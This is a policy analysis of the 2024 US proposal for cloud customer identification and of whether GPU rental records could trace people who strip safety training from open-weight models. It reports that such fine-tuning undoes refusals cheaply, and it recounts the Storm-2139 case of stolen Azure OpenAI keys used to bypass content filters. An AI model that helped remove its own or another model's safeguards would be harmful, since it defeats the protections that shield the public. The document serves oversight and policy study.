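# Cloud customer-identification rules and what GPU rental records can show about who modifies or runs open-weight AI models

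## Rented computing power, open-weight models and customer records

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the rental of processors, storage and networks on which customers run software they choose. AI developers use it heavily because the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most of the computation for training and running large models are expensive to buy and house. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed that American IaaS providers identify their customers and report foreign customers who train large AI models. The same records might also help a government learn who downloads a published model, removes the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and uses the result, and how often this happens. How much the records could show depends largely on how little computing the work needs, on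 the fact that a person can do it on a home computer, and on what providers know about their customers.

### Open weights and safeguards

A trained AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training has adjusted until the model gives useful outputs. The developer decides who can obtain them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, describes a range of options. At the closed end, the public cannot use the model at all. Other developers offer it only through an application or an interface that takes requests from customers' own software, as Anthropic does with Claude 4. Some let customers adapt the model through that interface while the weights stay on the developer's machines. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download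 and run. People often call these models open source, though most of their developers withhold the training code and data. Open-weight models can also be highly capable. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights eleven days later, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) cites independent measures that place it within one generation of the leading American models.

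Running a trained model to obtain outputs is called inference. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of data. A firm might use it to adapt a general model to drafting contracts, or a research group to adapt one to a language with few speakers. Developers also use it to train models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can undo that training with more fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, for under $200 of computing. A company that hosts a model can also use separate programs to filter what goes in and what comes out, but these filters don't apply when someone runs the weights elsewhere.

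A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may still lack the knowledge to help with them. Some developers now filter hazardous material out of training data, and OpenAI reported that versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models that it deliberately fine-tuned for harm did not reach its high-capability thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such results with some caution, because evaluators still find it hard to test reliably how well these defences hold against real attackers.

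For oversight, the most important difference is where the model runs. When a company hosts its model, every request passes through machines it controls, so it can log requests, close accounts, fix faults or shut the model down. But it may not know enough about its users to restrict access selectively. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time and so disabled the models for all customers worldwide.

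A developer that has published a model's weights can't control how people use the model or see what they do with it. The downloaded file runs without contacting the developer, so the developer has no requests to log and no way to shut the model off. If it finds a fault, it can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined person will find a copy that someone else saved or posted elsewhere. Rental records are relevant because, when people rent computing power to use a model, the supplier is the next party with some view of what they do with it.

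### Who rents out computing power, and what they learn about the buyer

The large cloud providers, or hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They sell GPU time alongside storage, databases and other business computing services. To open an AWS account, a customer provides an email address, contact information and a payment method, declares the account personal or business, and enters a code sent to a phone. Some accounts based in India go through an additional check. Providers may hold much more information than this. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, reviewed the privacy policies of six large and small providers and found that they covered legal names, government-issued identity documents, bank and tax details, device type and language, and users' IP addresses. However, a privacy policy lists what a company may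 collect, which is usually more than it collects from each customer.

Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda, are specialist cloud providers that rent out little besides GPUs. They grew because the hyperscalers had taken most of the supply of advanced chips, and they charge as much as 85 percent less than the hyperscalers, according to McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves*. Entering the market is comparatively easy because a newcomer need not build a hyperscaler's full range of services, so there are many providers. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked 209 providers and rated 84 of them. A government that wanted customer records from GPU clouds would therefore have to deal with about two hundred lesser-known firms as well as a few large corporations.

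These firms vary in what they ask of new customers. Heim and colleagues read the policies of six, including CoreWeave, Lambda and FluidStack. A business that signs a long contract for a large cluster will ordinarily have identified itself to the seller, but small customers may reveal much less. Vultr, an independent cloud company whose services include GPU rental, tells customers that a valid payment method "verifies your identity". The record is then only as reliable as the checks that the bank or payment company made when it took the payer on.

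Marketplace operators own few or none of the machines they list. They match renters with people and data centres that have spare GPUs, and take a share of the price. Attwood's *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers* classes Vast.ai as a marketplace. Vast.ai checks suppliers more closely than renters. Its *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue* says that anyone who wants to offer machines must complete identity verification. Opening an account to rent them takes a confirmed email address and some credit. This makes commercial sense, because renters need protection from dishonest hosts, while prepayment already protects hosts from renters who do not pay. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* criticises Vast.ai for telling renters the country of the underlying provider but not its name.

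A reseller buys capacity from a provider and sells it under its own name. The provider then has an accurate record of the reseller, its customer, but may have no record of the people who use the machines. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggested that providers of large-scale computing should look into such sub-letting "where relevant", which leaves unclear when they should do so.

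Finally, hosted services run or fine-tune models for the customer. The customer picks a model, open or closed, and sends it requests, or uploads a file of examples and receives a fine-tuned version. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, presumably because the customer never controls the hardware. But these services are the best placed of all sellers to see what customers do with open-weight models. They know which model the customer chose, and they can inspect the requests and training examples that pass through their software. Whether they do so depends on their policies, and the Anthropic episode shows that a company able to read every request may still be unsure of a user's nationality.

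Heim and colleagues write that a provider renting out bare machines typically cannot, by design, retain or inspect the customer's code and data. It does know which chips the customer rented and for how many hours, and it collects measures such as power draw and traffic between machines to keep the system working properly. Customers can falsify much of the identity information in these records but can hardly alter the billing data. A typical rental record is therefore better evidence of how much computing a customer used than of who the customer was.

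The amount of computing is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them, and for a modern data-centre GPU it is on the order of 10¹⁵. At exactly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one chip running without interruption performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, and ten thousand chips running for a hundred days perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵. That is the scale of frontier training, for which Heim and colleagues refer to tens of thousands of chips. Because providers bill by the hour for known chips, they can calculate an upper limit on any customer's total FLOP without inspecting the job itself.

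### Know your customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require private businesses to identify their customers and keep the proof, come from banking. Under the Bank Secrecy Act and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, American financial institutions must run a customer identification programme, identify the individuals behind corporate customers, look harder at higher-risk customers, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Egan and Heim, who proposed applying this model to computing, drew cautionary lessons from its history. Regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people with something to hide split their money into smaller sums, a practice known as structuring, which later became a crime in its own right.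 Egan and Heim also cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. When they wrote, in 2023, no rule required US cloud companies to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips.

### Three uses of a rental record

Discussions of know-your-customer (KYC) rules for computing tend to conflate the different ways a government might use the records, and a scheme that works for one use can be useless for another.

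In automatic reporting, the provider tells the government whenever a customer meets a condition fixed in advance, as a bank does with large cash transactions. The 2024 proposal included such a requirement for large training runs. These reports cover only customers who meet the condition, and Egan and Heim acknowledged that a threshold set for frontier models would miss smaller models that malicious people can already use. They opposed lowering the threshold to catch everything, arguing that the government would receive too much information to be useful and the industry would face a heavy burden.

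Screening means searching all accounts for suspicious ones without any prior lead. It needs some visible feature that distinguishes suspicious customers, and it is hard to say what this would be when the provider rents out bare machines. Someone who fine-tunes a model to stop refusing requests may rent the same chips for the same few hours as someone who fine-tunes it to draft contracts. Their training data would differ, but the provider does not see it.

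Lookup begins with an account that investigators already suspect, perhaps because a victim's logs contain an internet address belonging to a cloud company. They ask the company to identify the customer. Heim and colleagues call this post-incident attribution and compare it with the records that telephone companies and banks keep for the police. They treat it separately because the provider can keep records without analysing them, and in many cases would hand them over only in response to a warrant or some other existing legal power. Lookup therefore requires much less of the provider than screening does, and intrudes on fewer people. Its drawback is that the lead must come from elsewhere, so the records go unused if no one notices the misuse.

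### Why a government might want the evidence

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, considered whether the United States should restrict the publication of powerful models' weights. It concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out permanently. It advised collecting evidence, comparing it with thresholds chosen beforehand, and acting if a model's risks came to outweigh its benefits by a sufficient margin. It listed "downstream indicators of risk", or signs of what happens after release, among the things to watch. Records of who modifies open-weight models, and what some of those people go on to do, would be evidence of this kind. They would help show whether people who could misuse a model do so in any number, which laboratory tests cannot show.

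US policy has since remained permissive, though the matter is not settled. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the administration's voluntary review of advanced models would exclude open ones. The exemption covers models made by US companies, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. Chinese open-weight models worry officials more. By mid-November, officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of these models but had stopped short of restricting them, according to a Reuters story published by NDTV as *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its priorities tools for tracing harmful models already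 in circulation to their origin, on the grounds that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public.

NTIA recognized a timing problem with restricting open-weight models. A restriction works best before any open-weight model has the capability in question, because afterwards nobody may be able to remove it. But evidence strong enough to justify the restriction may arise only once models with that capability exist. Rental records provide this kind of late evidence, because they show what people did with models already released. They could inform a decision about the next release or help identify a particular offender, but they cannot help anyone recall the model the offender used.

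## What the 2024 proposal would have recorded about customers

The proposal began as a measure against hacking. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021). It described foreign hackers who rented American servers to steal data or attack critical infrastructure, then destroyed the evidence and moved to other servers before investigators could obtain information through legal process. Foreign resellers helped them avoid detection. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records about them. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US economic sanctions.

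The Department of Commerce took three years to issue the proposal. In September 2021 it published a list of questions, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), under the same title as the order. It asked whether a duty to check foreign customers would in practice mean checking every customer, and whether providers knew who used the capacity that their customers resold. It received 21 comments. Commenters said that providers had no uniform set of sign-up details, but normally asked for an email address and a payment method.

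Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, added AI to the scheme. It directed the Department of Commerce to require providers to report foreign customers who train certain large AI models, and to ensure that foreign resellers verify their own customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined the two orders in one proposed rule, the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29, 2024 (89 Fed. Reg. 5698–5735), with comments open until April 29. The BIS announcement, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), compared the scheme to the know-your-customer (KYC) requirements of other industries.

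The draft kept the first order's definition of malicious cyber-enabled activity, which covers unauthorised attempts to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information on them. Removing a model's safeguards would not by itself fit that definition, and neither would asking the modified model for help with a weapon. But the duty to identify customers did not depend on what they did with the machines, so a provider would have kept the same record for a foreign customer modifying an open-weight model as for one hacking or running a shop's website.

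### What the record would contain

Each provider would have had to write a Customer Identification Program (CIP) setting out how it would collect, check and store customers' details. It could have fitted the CIP to its size, products and risks, as long as it met minimum requirements.

Providers would have had to collect a minimum set of details about each foreign customer. An individual would give a full legal name, a home or business street address, and the places from which they would use the service. A company would give every name it did business under, its principal place of business, the jurisdiction where it was organised, and the names of its beneficial owners. The provider would also record an email address, a telephone number, and the means and source of payment, which could include a card or account number, a transaction identifier, or a cryptocurrency wallet address.

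The last item was the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the customer used or administered the account, with the date and time of each use. An investigator would probably value this item most, because it can tie a named person to a particular machine at a particular moment. Its scope is unclear, though. The draft says a provider must obtain the IP addresses before it opens an account, but most of them can only be collected afterwards. It also describes them as "related to ongoing verification" of the customer's control of the account. A provider could read that phrase as a duty to log every visit, or to keep only the addresses it uses to check that the same customer still controls the account.

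Commerce dropped one item that Trump's order had asked for, a national identification number. It concluded from public comments that verifying such numbers would burden providers unduly and was not needed to establish identity.

The draft extended the same collection and checks to a customer's beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercised substantial control over the customer or who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of it. If a company had five equal shareholders, none would meet the ownership test, so the provider could identify a beneficial owner only by substantial control. Commerce was still asking the public what "substantial control" should mean. Customers would have had to tell the provider when they added a beneficial owner, and the provider would have had to recheck its information from time to time.

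The proposal's required minimum included no usage data, so providers would not have had to record which chips a customer rented, for how many hours, or what software ran on them. Providers would ordinarily have the first two in their billing systems, but the proposal set no period for keeping them. It would therefore have improved records of who customers were, while leaving each company to decide what records of computing use to keep.

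### Checking the details and keeping them

Providers would have had to verify a foreign customer's identity well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that they knew who the customer was. Commerce would have let them use documents, other methods, or both. Their CIPs would have had to name any documents they accepted, explain how they would establish that the documents were valid, and describe any other methods. The draft does not list acceptable documents or give an example of a non-documentary method.

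Commerce asked whether it should require particular checks, such as email or payment verification, and whether referring to federal digital identity guidelines would help. A company such as Vultr, which treats a valid payment method as proof of identity, might have argued that its existing practice was good enough. Commerce could have disagreed, because the proposal would have let it inspect any provider's customer identification program and require changes. The strictness of the standard would have depended on how Commerce used that power.

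The CIP also had to state when the provider would refuse to open an account, when it would close one, and what a legitimate customer could do after failing the check by mistake. The draft is inconsistent about timing. It requires verification before an account opens, but it also lets a provider set terms on which a customer may use an account while the check continues, perhaps with restricted permissions or closer monitoring. Commerce asked for views on whether to allow early access at all. Early access matters little for a firm that signs a year's contract, but a person who needs one GPU for four hours could finish before the check was complete, and the provider would then hold a record of a customer it had failed to identify.

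The provider would have to keep everything it collected about a foreign customer, a copy or description of any document it relied on, the method and result of any other check, and a record of how it resolved discrepancies. It would have to keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. Commerce chose two years so that law enforcement could still obtain the information if an account later came under suspicion. For a short rental, the two years would often start on the day the account opened, because that is also the day it was last used.

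Providers would have kept these files themselves. One stated purpose of the draft was to make it easier to answer law enforcement requests for such records, and it would have required providers to limit access to employees who needed it and to protect the files with encryption or similar means. This design suits looking up particular customers rather than screening all of them. The Commerce Department would have received customers' names only in the reports on AI training runs, which covered far fewer people.

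### Who counted as foreign

The draft rule defined a "US person" as any US citizen, lawful permanent resident or entity organised under US law, and any person located in the United States. Everyone else was foreign. The definition covered an American living in Beijing and a Chinese tourist while in Boston. A company registered in Delaware was also a US person, but its account would fall within the rule if it had a foreign beneficial owner.

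Commerce said in the draft's introduction that providers would collect basic details from all prospective customers but verify identity only for foreign ones. This would have given providers a name, address and payment record for every customer. The rule text, however, lists minimum details only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, and requires providers to keep records only about them. For everyone else, the provider needs enough information to determine that the customer is a US person, after which the rule no longer applies to the account.

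It can be hard to determine whether a customer is foreign, since a foreigner could avoid the check by claiming to be American. The proposal required "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who made that claim. One clause exempts an account once the provider has verified, by the same documentary or other methods, that the customer and all beneficial owners are US persons. On that reading, Americans would have had to prove their identity to be exempt from a rule about foreigners, an outcome Commerce had asked about in 2021. The proposal's introduction says they would not. A final rule would have had to resolve this conflict, and the result would have determined whether providers held reliable identity records for Americans. Commerce also asked whether it should require providers to delete data on accounts that turned out to belong wholly to US persons.

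### Which providers the rule covered

The duties would have applied to any US person that offered an IaaS product, even as a free trial. The definition covered virtual servers, where several customers share a physical machine, and "bare-metal" servers, where one customer has the whole machine. It also covered some services that have little to do with AI, such as content delivery networks and proxy services, but not domain name registration.

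A hosted service that runs an open-weight model for its customers, or fine-tunes one on examples they upload, would probably have fallen outside the definition, because its customers cannot run their own software on it. The draft would therefore not have covered the sellers best able to see misuse. This limit followed from the first order, which was about rented servers. Some of the 2021 commenters had also asked Commerce to exclude other kinds of cloud service.

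American resellers would have counted as providers, though a reseller could have adopted the CIP of the company whose capacity it sold. An American provider could have dealt with a foreign reseller only if the reseller maintained a CIP that met the same customer-identification standards. The provider would have had to give Commerce a copy of the reseller's CIP within ten days of a request, and to end the relationship within 30 days of learning that the reseller had not corrected a failure.

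The proposed rule did not cover foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Commenters had argued in 2021 that including them would exceed the scope of the order, and Commerce agreed. An Irish subsidiary that rented out its own machines in Dublin would not have needed a CIP, but a branch office of the American company would have. If the subsidiary instead resold its parent's capacity through an account with the parent, it would presumably have counted as a foreign reseller. Large providers often contract with customers abroad through local companies, so this distinction could have affected many accounts.

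The draft set no minimum size for providers. Commerce considered excluding small firms but decided against it, reasoning that attackers could also use a small provider to do damage. The draft also had no provision on marketplaces that match renters with the owners of spare GPUs. Read literally, the definition might have required a customer identification program (CIP) from a US student who rented out a gaming computer. Putting that duty on the marketplace would have been more sensible.

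### The exemption for abuse-deterrence programmes

A provider could have avoided the CIP by setting up an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The provider would identify "red flags", patterns that suggest malicious cyber activity, then watch for them and respond when they appeared. Red flags could include suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity, or a warning from a victim or the police. The provider might respond by contacting the customer, monitoring or suspending the account, or notifying law enforcement.

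A provider seeking an exemption would apply to the Secretary of Commerce, who would consult the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The Commerce Secretary would also consider whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with investigators and whether it joined an industry consortium that shares and analyses data on abuse. Senior management would have to approve the provider's abuse-deterrence programme, and the provider would have to report on it every year. The Commerce Secretary could withdraw the exemption at any time. An exempt provider would still have to report large AI training runs.

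In effect, the exemption would have replaced identification with screening. This makes sense for hacking, because an account that attacks other computers often produces unusual traffic and complaints from its victims. Someone who modifies a model on a rented machine need not attack anybody, so they are unlikely to set off a red flag, and an exempt provider would have had no duty under the rule to know who they were. The largest companies would have been best placed to win exemptions because they have established security teams, so a large share of the market might have lacked identification records.

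### One GPU for an evening

The table shows what the proposed rule would have required of an American provider with no exemption if two customers had opened accounts, one a Brazilian in São Paulo and the other an American in Chicago. In this example, each customer rents one GPU from 7 to 11 p.m. and never returns.

| Item | Customer in São Paulo | Customer in Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, email, telephone | Collect and keep | Collect what is needed to establish US status |
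| Payment details | Collect and keep | No duty |
| IP addresses, with dates and times | Collect and keep, at least for verification | No duty |
| Proof of identity | Verify, and keep a copy or description of the evidence | Check the claim to be a US person with reasonable diligence |
| Retention | At least two years after closure or last use | No duty |
| Type of GPU and hours used | No duty | No duty |
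| Model, data and outputs | No duty | No duty |

The gap between the two would have been narrower in practice. For its own purposes, the provider would hold the Chicago customer's email address, payment details and billing entry for four GPU-hours. It might also use one sign-up form for everyone, because it could not know who was foreign without asking. The main differences would be the evidence that the name was genuine and how long the provider had to keep it.

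If investigators a year later traced an attack to an IP address that the provider had assigned to one of these machines that evening, they could ask who had been using the machine. For the São Paulo customer, they would receive a verified name, a street address and the times of access. The provider's records on the Chicago customer would contain whatever it had happened to keep, which might be a lot or only an email address and the last digits of a card.

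Neither record would show what had happened on the machine. The provider's files would be the same whether the customers had spent the evening removing the safeguards from an open-weight model or rendering animations. A modified model is also a file, which its maker can copy to another computer before eleven o'clock. The São Paulo customer could still be using the model after the provider had lawfully deleted the record.

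### What Commerce would have received, and its powers

The 2024 proposal would have required each provider to notify Commerce that it had a CIP and to certify it again every year. A new provider would have had to notify Commerce before giving any foreign customer an account. Providers would have reported the tools they used to verify identity and detect malicious activity, the number of their customers, a list of their foreign resellers, and the number of foreign accounts whose holders they had not verified. They would also have explained what they were doing about those accounts and when they would close them. Commerce could have assessed a provider's compliance and requested an audit. These reports would not have named customers, but they would have given the government its first systematic count of American-owned providers of computing power and of the foreign customers they had failed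 to identify.

The draft also carried over two "special measures" from the first order. The Secretary could prohibit or restrict accounts held by people in a foreign country if a significant number of people there offered or obtained American IaaS products for malicious cyber activity. The Secretary could do the same to an individual foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Before imposing either measure, the Secretary would have to consult other departments and consider the harm to American providers and legitimate business. A measure would last for up to a year unless the Secretary extended it. Commerce gave two different delays before a measure would take effect, 30 days in the introduction and 180 in the rule text.

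Violations would have carried IEEPA's penalties. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A willful violation was a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. These penalties were mainly for providers that failed to maintain a CIP, file a certification or obey an order. The proposal specifically prohibited misleading Commerce but did not specifically prohibit giving a provider a false name, though other laws against fraud might apply.

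### Costs

The Department of Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure was its count of the core IaaS providers operating in the United States. The upper figure added all 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers, though the department acknowledged that most of them probably did not resell IaaS. Neither figure is a count of the companies that rent out GPUs. SemiAnalysis was tracking 209 GPU clouds by 2025, not all of them American, which suggests that 25 was too low even without counting resellers.

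Commerce estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total, with one-off costs spread over ten years. The range is wide mostly because the two estimates use different numbers of firms and new accounts. In the low estimate, 20 firms each open 100 new accounts a year that are subject to the rule, or 2,000 across the industry, which is hard to believe when the leading companies sell worldwide. In the high estimate, 1,837 firms each open 1,000, or about 1.8 million. Commerce assumed that checking a new customer would take an operations manager about 20 minutes and cost $39.

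Both estimates count only new accounts, although Commerce wrote of collecting information from existing customers too. They also exclude what foreign resellers would spend on running their own programmes. Commerce miscalculated its own cost of reviewing notifications as $409,200, when the figures it multiplied (500 notifications, two staff, ten hours each and $102.30 an hour) come to $1,023,000. It did not put a value on the benefits because it lacked data on how many attacks use rented infrastructure and what they cost.

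The average check costs little compared with a corporate contract, but it may well cost more than renting one GPU for an evening. A provider that depends on small rentals would have had a reason to automate the check, raise its prices or turn foreign customers away.

### Objections to the proposal

Much of the debate about the scheme took place before BIS wrote the draft. Commenters in 2021 generally supported verifying the identity of all prospective customers, and many wanted record-keeping across a wide range of products. Universal verification would have removed the need to tell foreigners from Americans, but the order gave Commerce a mandate only for foreign persons. Other commenters asked for flexibility to match checks to risk, and Commerce mostly agreed, letting providers choose their own methods.

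Some commenters raised concerns about privacy law, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's consumer privacy act. Commerce replied that it had tried to make the rule consistent with such laws. It said that either the laws did not protect the information or an exemption allowed its collection, but it did not specify which exemption would cover which item. Providers would have kept a substantial file on every foreign customer, including a street address, a card number and a log of access times, for at least two years, although nearly all of these customers are innocent. The files would also be a valuable target for the kind of hackers the rule was meant to catch, which is presumably why Commerce included limits on access.

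Some commenters also worried about competition, warning that the threat of special measures would send foreign customers to providers outside the United States. The identity check itself could have the same effect, at least on customers who had something to hide or disliked handing over identity documents. A stricter rule would then make American records less complete. Commerce answered that it had tried to limit the costs to American business, and the Secretary would have had to consider competitive harm before imposing a special measure. The only comparable safeguard for the ordinary check was the exemption. A few commenters opposed all exemptions because they thought exemptions would defeat the order's purpose.

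The scheme's effectiveness was still disputed after the draft appeared. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, agreed that foreign actors should not be able to exploit American cloud computing for malicious cyber activity, but argued that deficiencies in the proposed solutions would make them ineffective. Some commenters had told Commerce in 2021 that malicious actors were savvy enough to avoid identity verification. The reasonable-belief standard only partly solves this problem, because a provider can meet it by carefully checking the evidence a customer presents, and a determined customer may present someone else's evidence.

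## When the account holder is not the real user

An identity check can establish who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. In 2024 the Department of Commerce cited both the hackers' habit of moving between servers, which had prompted the first order, and foreign resellers who "might not track identity". If a reseller doesn't, a court order served on the American provider may produce only the reseller's name. Commerce also noted that when the government loses an attacker's trail, it has more trouble identifying the attacker's other victims and helping them defend their networks.

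Several cases from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to the commenters' doubt that identity checks would stop capable attackers, because the customer on file can be compared with the people behind the activity. The cases concern stolen access to an AI service, scam websites on American clouds, and AI servers that smugglers allegedly sent to China. None involves someone who rented a GPU to remove a model's safeguards.

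### Stolen keys to an AI service

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's machines and filters both requests and results. To use it, a customer must open an Azure account with an accurate name, location and contact details, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Virginia. Each request the customer's software sends includes an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account. In late July 2024 Microsoft found that people were using customers' keys to generate content it prohibits, such as sexual images of celebrities. Thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

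The account records would have identified the companies whose keys were stolen. Those companies' details may well have been accurate, and a stricter check at sign-up would have made them more reliable but would not have helped identify the thieves. The records still helped somewhat, since Microsoft could contact the companies.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024. Two months later it amended the complaint to name four, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and accused them of supplying the tools and stolen access behind a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft had also identified a person in Illinois and, according to its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), another in Florida, but withheld both names because criminal cases might follow. It knew much less about the people who used the tools. The complaint lists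 seven, four by alias and three by the country where they seem to live. Someone who emailed Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one of the network's services had more than 3,500 users. That figure is unconfirmed, but if it is even roughly right, the investigation found very few of them.

Much of what Microsoft has published about how the members were identified concerns their own behaviour. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on, and unsealed the filings in January 2025. People on channels that Microsoft was monitoring began guessing who the unnamed defendants were, and one post claimed that a member known as "Fiz" had leaked his real first name on two websites for programmers. Suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another.

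Account records may also have helped. The complaint attributes several of the identifications to "investigation and discovery", and discovery lets a party to a lawsuit demand evidence from others, including outside companies. The group stored its images on a computer it used at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Virginia. The account file for that machine would have been a rental record of the kind the 2024 proposal concerned, but it is unclear from Microsoft's description of the investigation whether the file helped identify anyone.

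Microsoft could notice the theft because it ran the models. It scans requests and outputs for abuse and ordinarily stores them for up to 30 days. A company that rents out bare machines doesn't see this activity, so it would more likely learn of a stolen account when a customer disputes a bill. Investigators would then find the victim's name, address and payment details in the account records. Only the log of internet addresses would relate to the thief, and it might lead no further than another rented machine.

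### Accounts that nobody paid for

Funnull was a content delivery network, a business that carries websites' traffic through servers in many places. The US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* describes how the company bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to criminals, who used them for fake investment sites. The Treasury sanctioned Funnull in May 2025, linking it to most of the virtual-currency investment scam sites reported to the FBI. It said American victims had reported losses of more than $200 million, an average of over $150,000 each.

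Amazon gave a different explanation of how Funnull got its addresses there. The cybercrime news site Krebs on Security (2025) quoted the company as saying that the accounts had used "fraudulent methods" to get infrastructure "for which it never pays". Amazon had suspended every account it knew of, but would not tell researchers whether the users had taken over other customers' accounts, paid with stolen cards or used some other method. *Infrastructure Laundering*, a report by Silent Push, the security firm that investigated the network, concluded that Funnull was probably using fraudulent or stolen accounts. New addresses kept appearing every few weeks although Amazon and Microsoft were banning the old ones.

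Without access to customer files, Silent Push traced the addresses behind large numbers of scam and gambling sites to the same network. Silent Push researcher Zach Edwards was surprised that Amazon could say it had caught this activity more than 1,200 times without connecting the addresses to one Chinese company. Amazon complained that Silent Push had never reported its findings through the proper channel. Comparing the names on the accounts would have revealed little if they were false or belonged to unrelated people. The accounts had a common use, which was visible because the websites were public, but a modified model on a rented GPU may have no public presence.

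The case also weakens the idea, expressed in Vultr's terms, that a valid payment method verifies identity. Amazon was losing money on these accounts, so it had a strong commercial reason to detect them at sign-up, yet people kept opening new ones. An identity rule would have added a legal duty to check identity, and might still have helped by requiring evidence beyond a payment card.

The Treasury named an administrator of Funnull, a Chinese national who had spreadsheets on the staff and their tasks, which included assigning website names to criminals. It did not explain how it had learned of the spreadsheets or name any of the criminals who had bought the addresses.

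### Hosting firms that protect their customers

Some resellers know who their customers are, or at least who pays, and charge to keep that secret. This is known in the trade as bulletproof hosting. In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a St Petersburg company that had rented servers to ransomware operators and to the operators of Meduza, a program that steals passwords and other personal data. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, Aeza leased internet addresses to criminals through a British branch. Anyone tracing one of those addresses would probably have reached a company in Britain first.

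The Treasury named four of Aeza's leaders, three of whom each owned 33 percent of it. If Aeza had rented machines from an American company under the 2024 proposal and described itself truthfully, the American company would have had those three owners' names on file, because each passed the 25 percent test for a beneficial owner. Its file would not have included the names of the people behind Meduza, who were Aeza's customers.

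The proposal's rules for foreign resellers were meant to prevent this, but a company whose customers pay it to ignore legal demands would be unlikely to comply. It would lose the account and might return under another name. Something like this happened after the sanctions. In November 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore, which the news site The Record describes as a front for Aeza.

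At the same time, the two governments named three people at another Russian host, Media Land, including a man who allegedly collected customers' payments. Someone there must have had records of the payments, but an investigator could not obtain them by asking. Paul Foster, a senior official quoted in the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*, expected the sanctions to make it harder for criminals to plan and profit from their schemes. That hope is reasonable and doesn't depend on identifying the host's customers.

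### Front companies and false documents

Like cloud providers, companies that sell AI servers have to ask who the real user is, because US export controls depend on where the equipment ends up and who will use it. Sellers have much more reason to check a buyer closely, since one order may be worth tens of millions of dollars. If false documents get past sellers, they will also get past a cloud provider that spends a few minutes on each new account.

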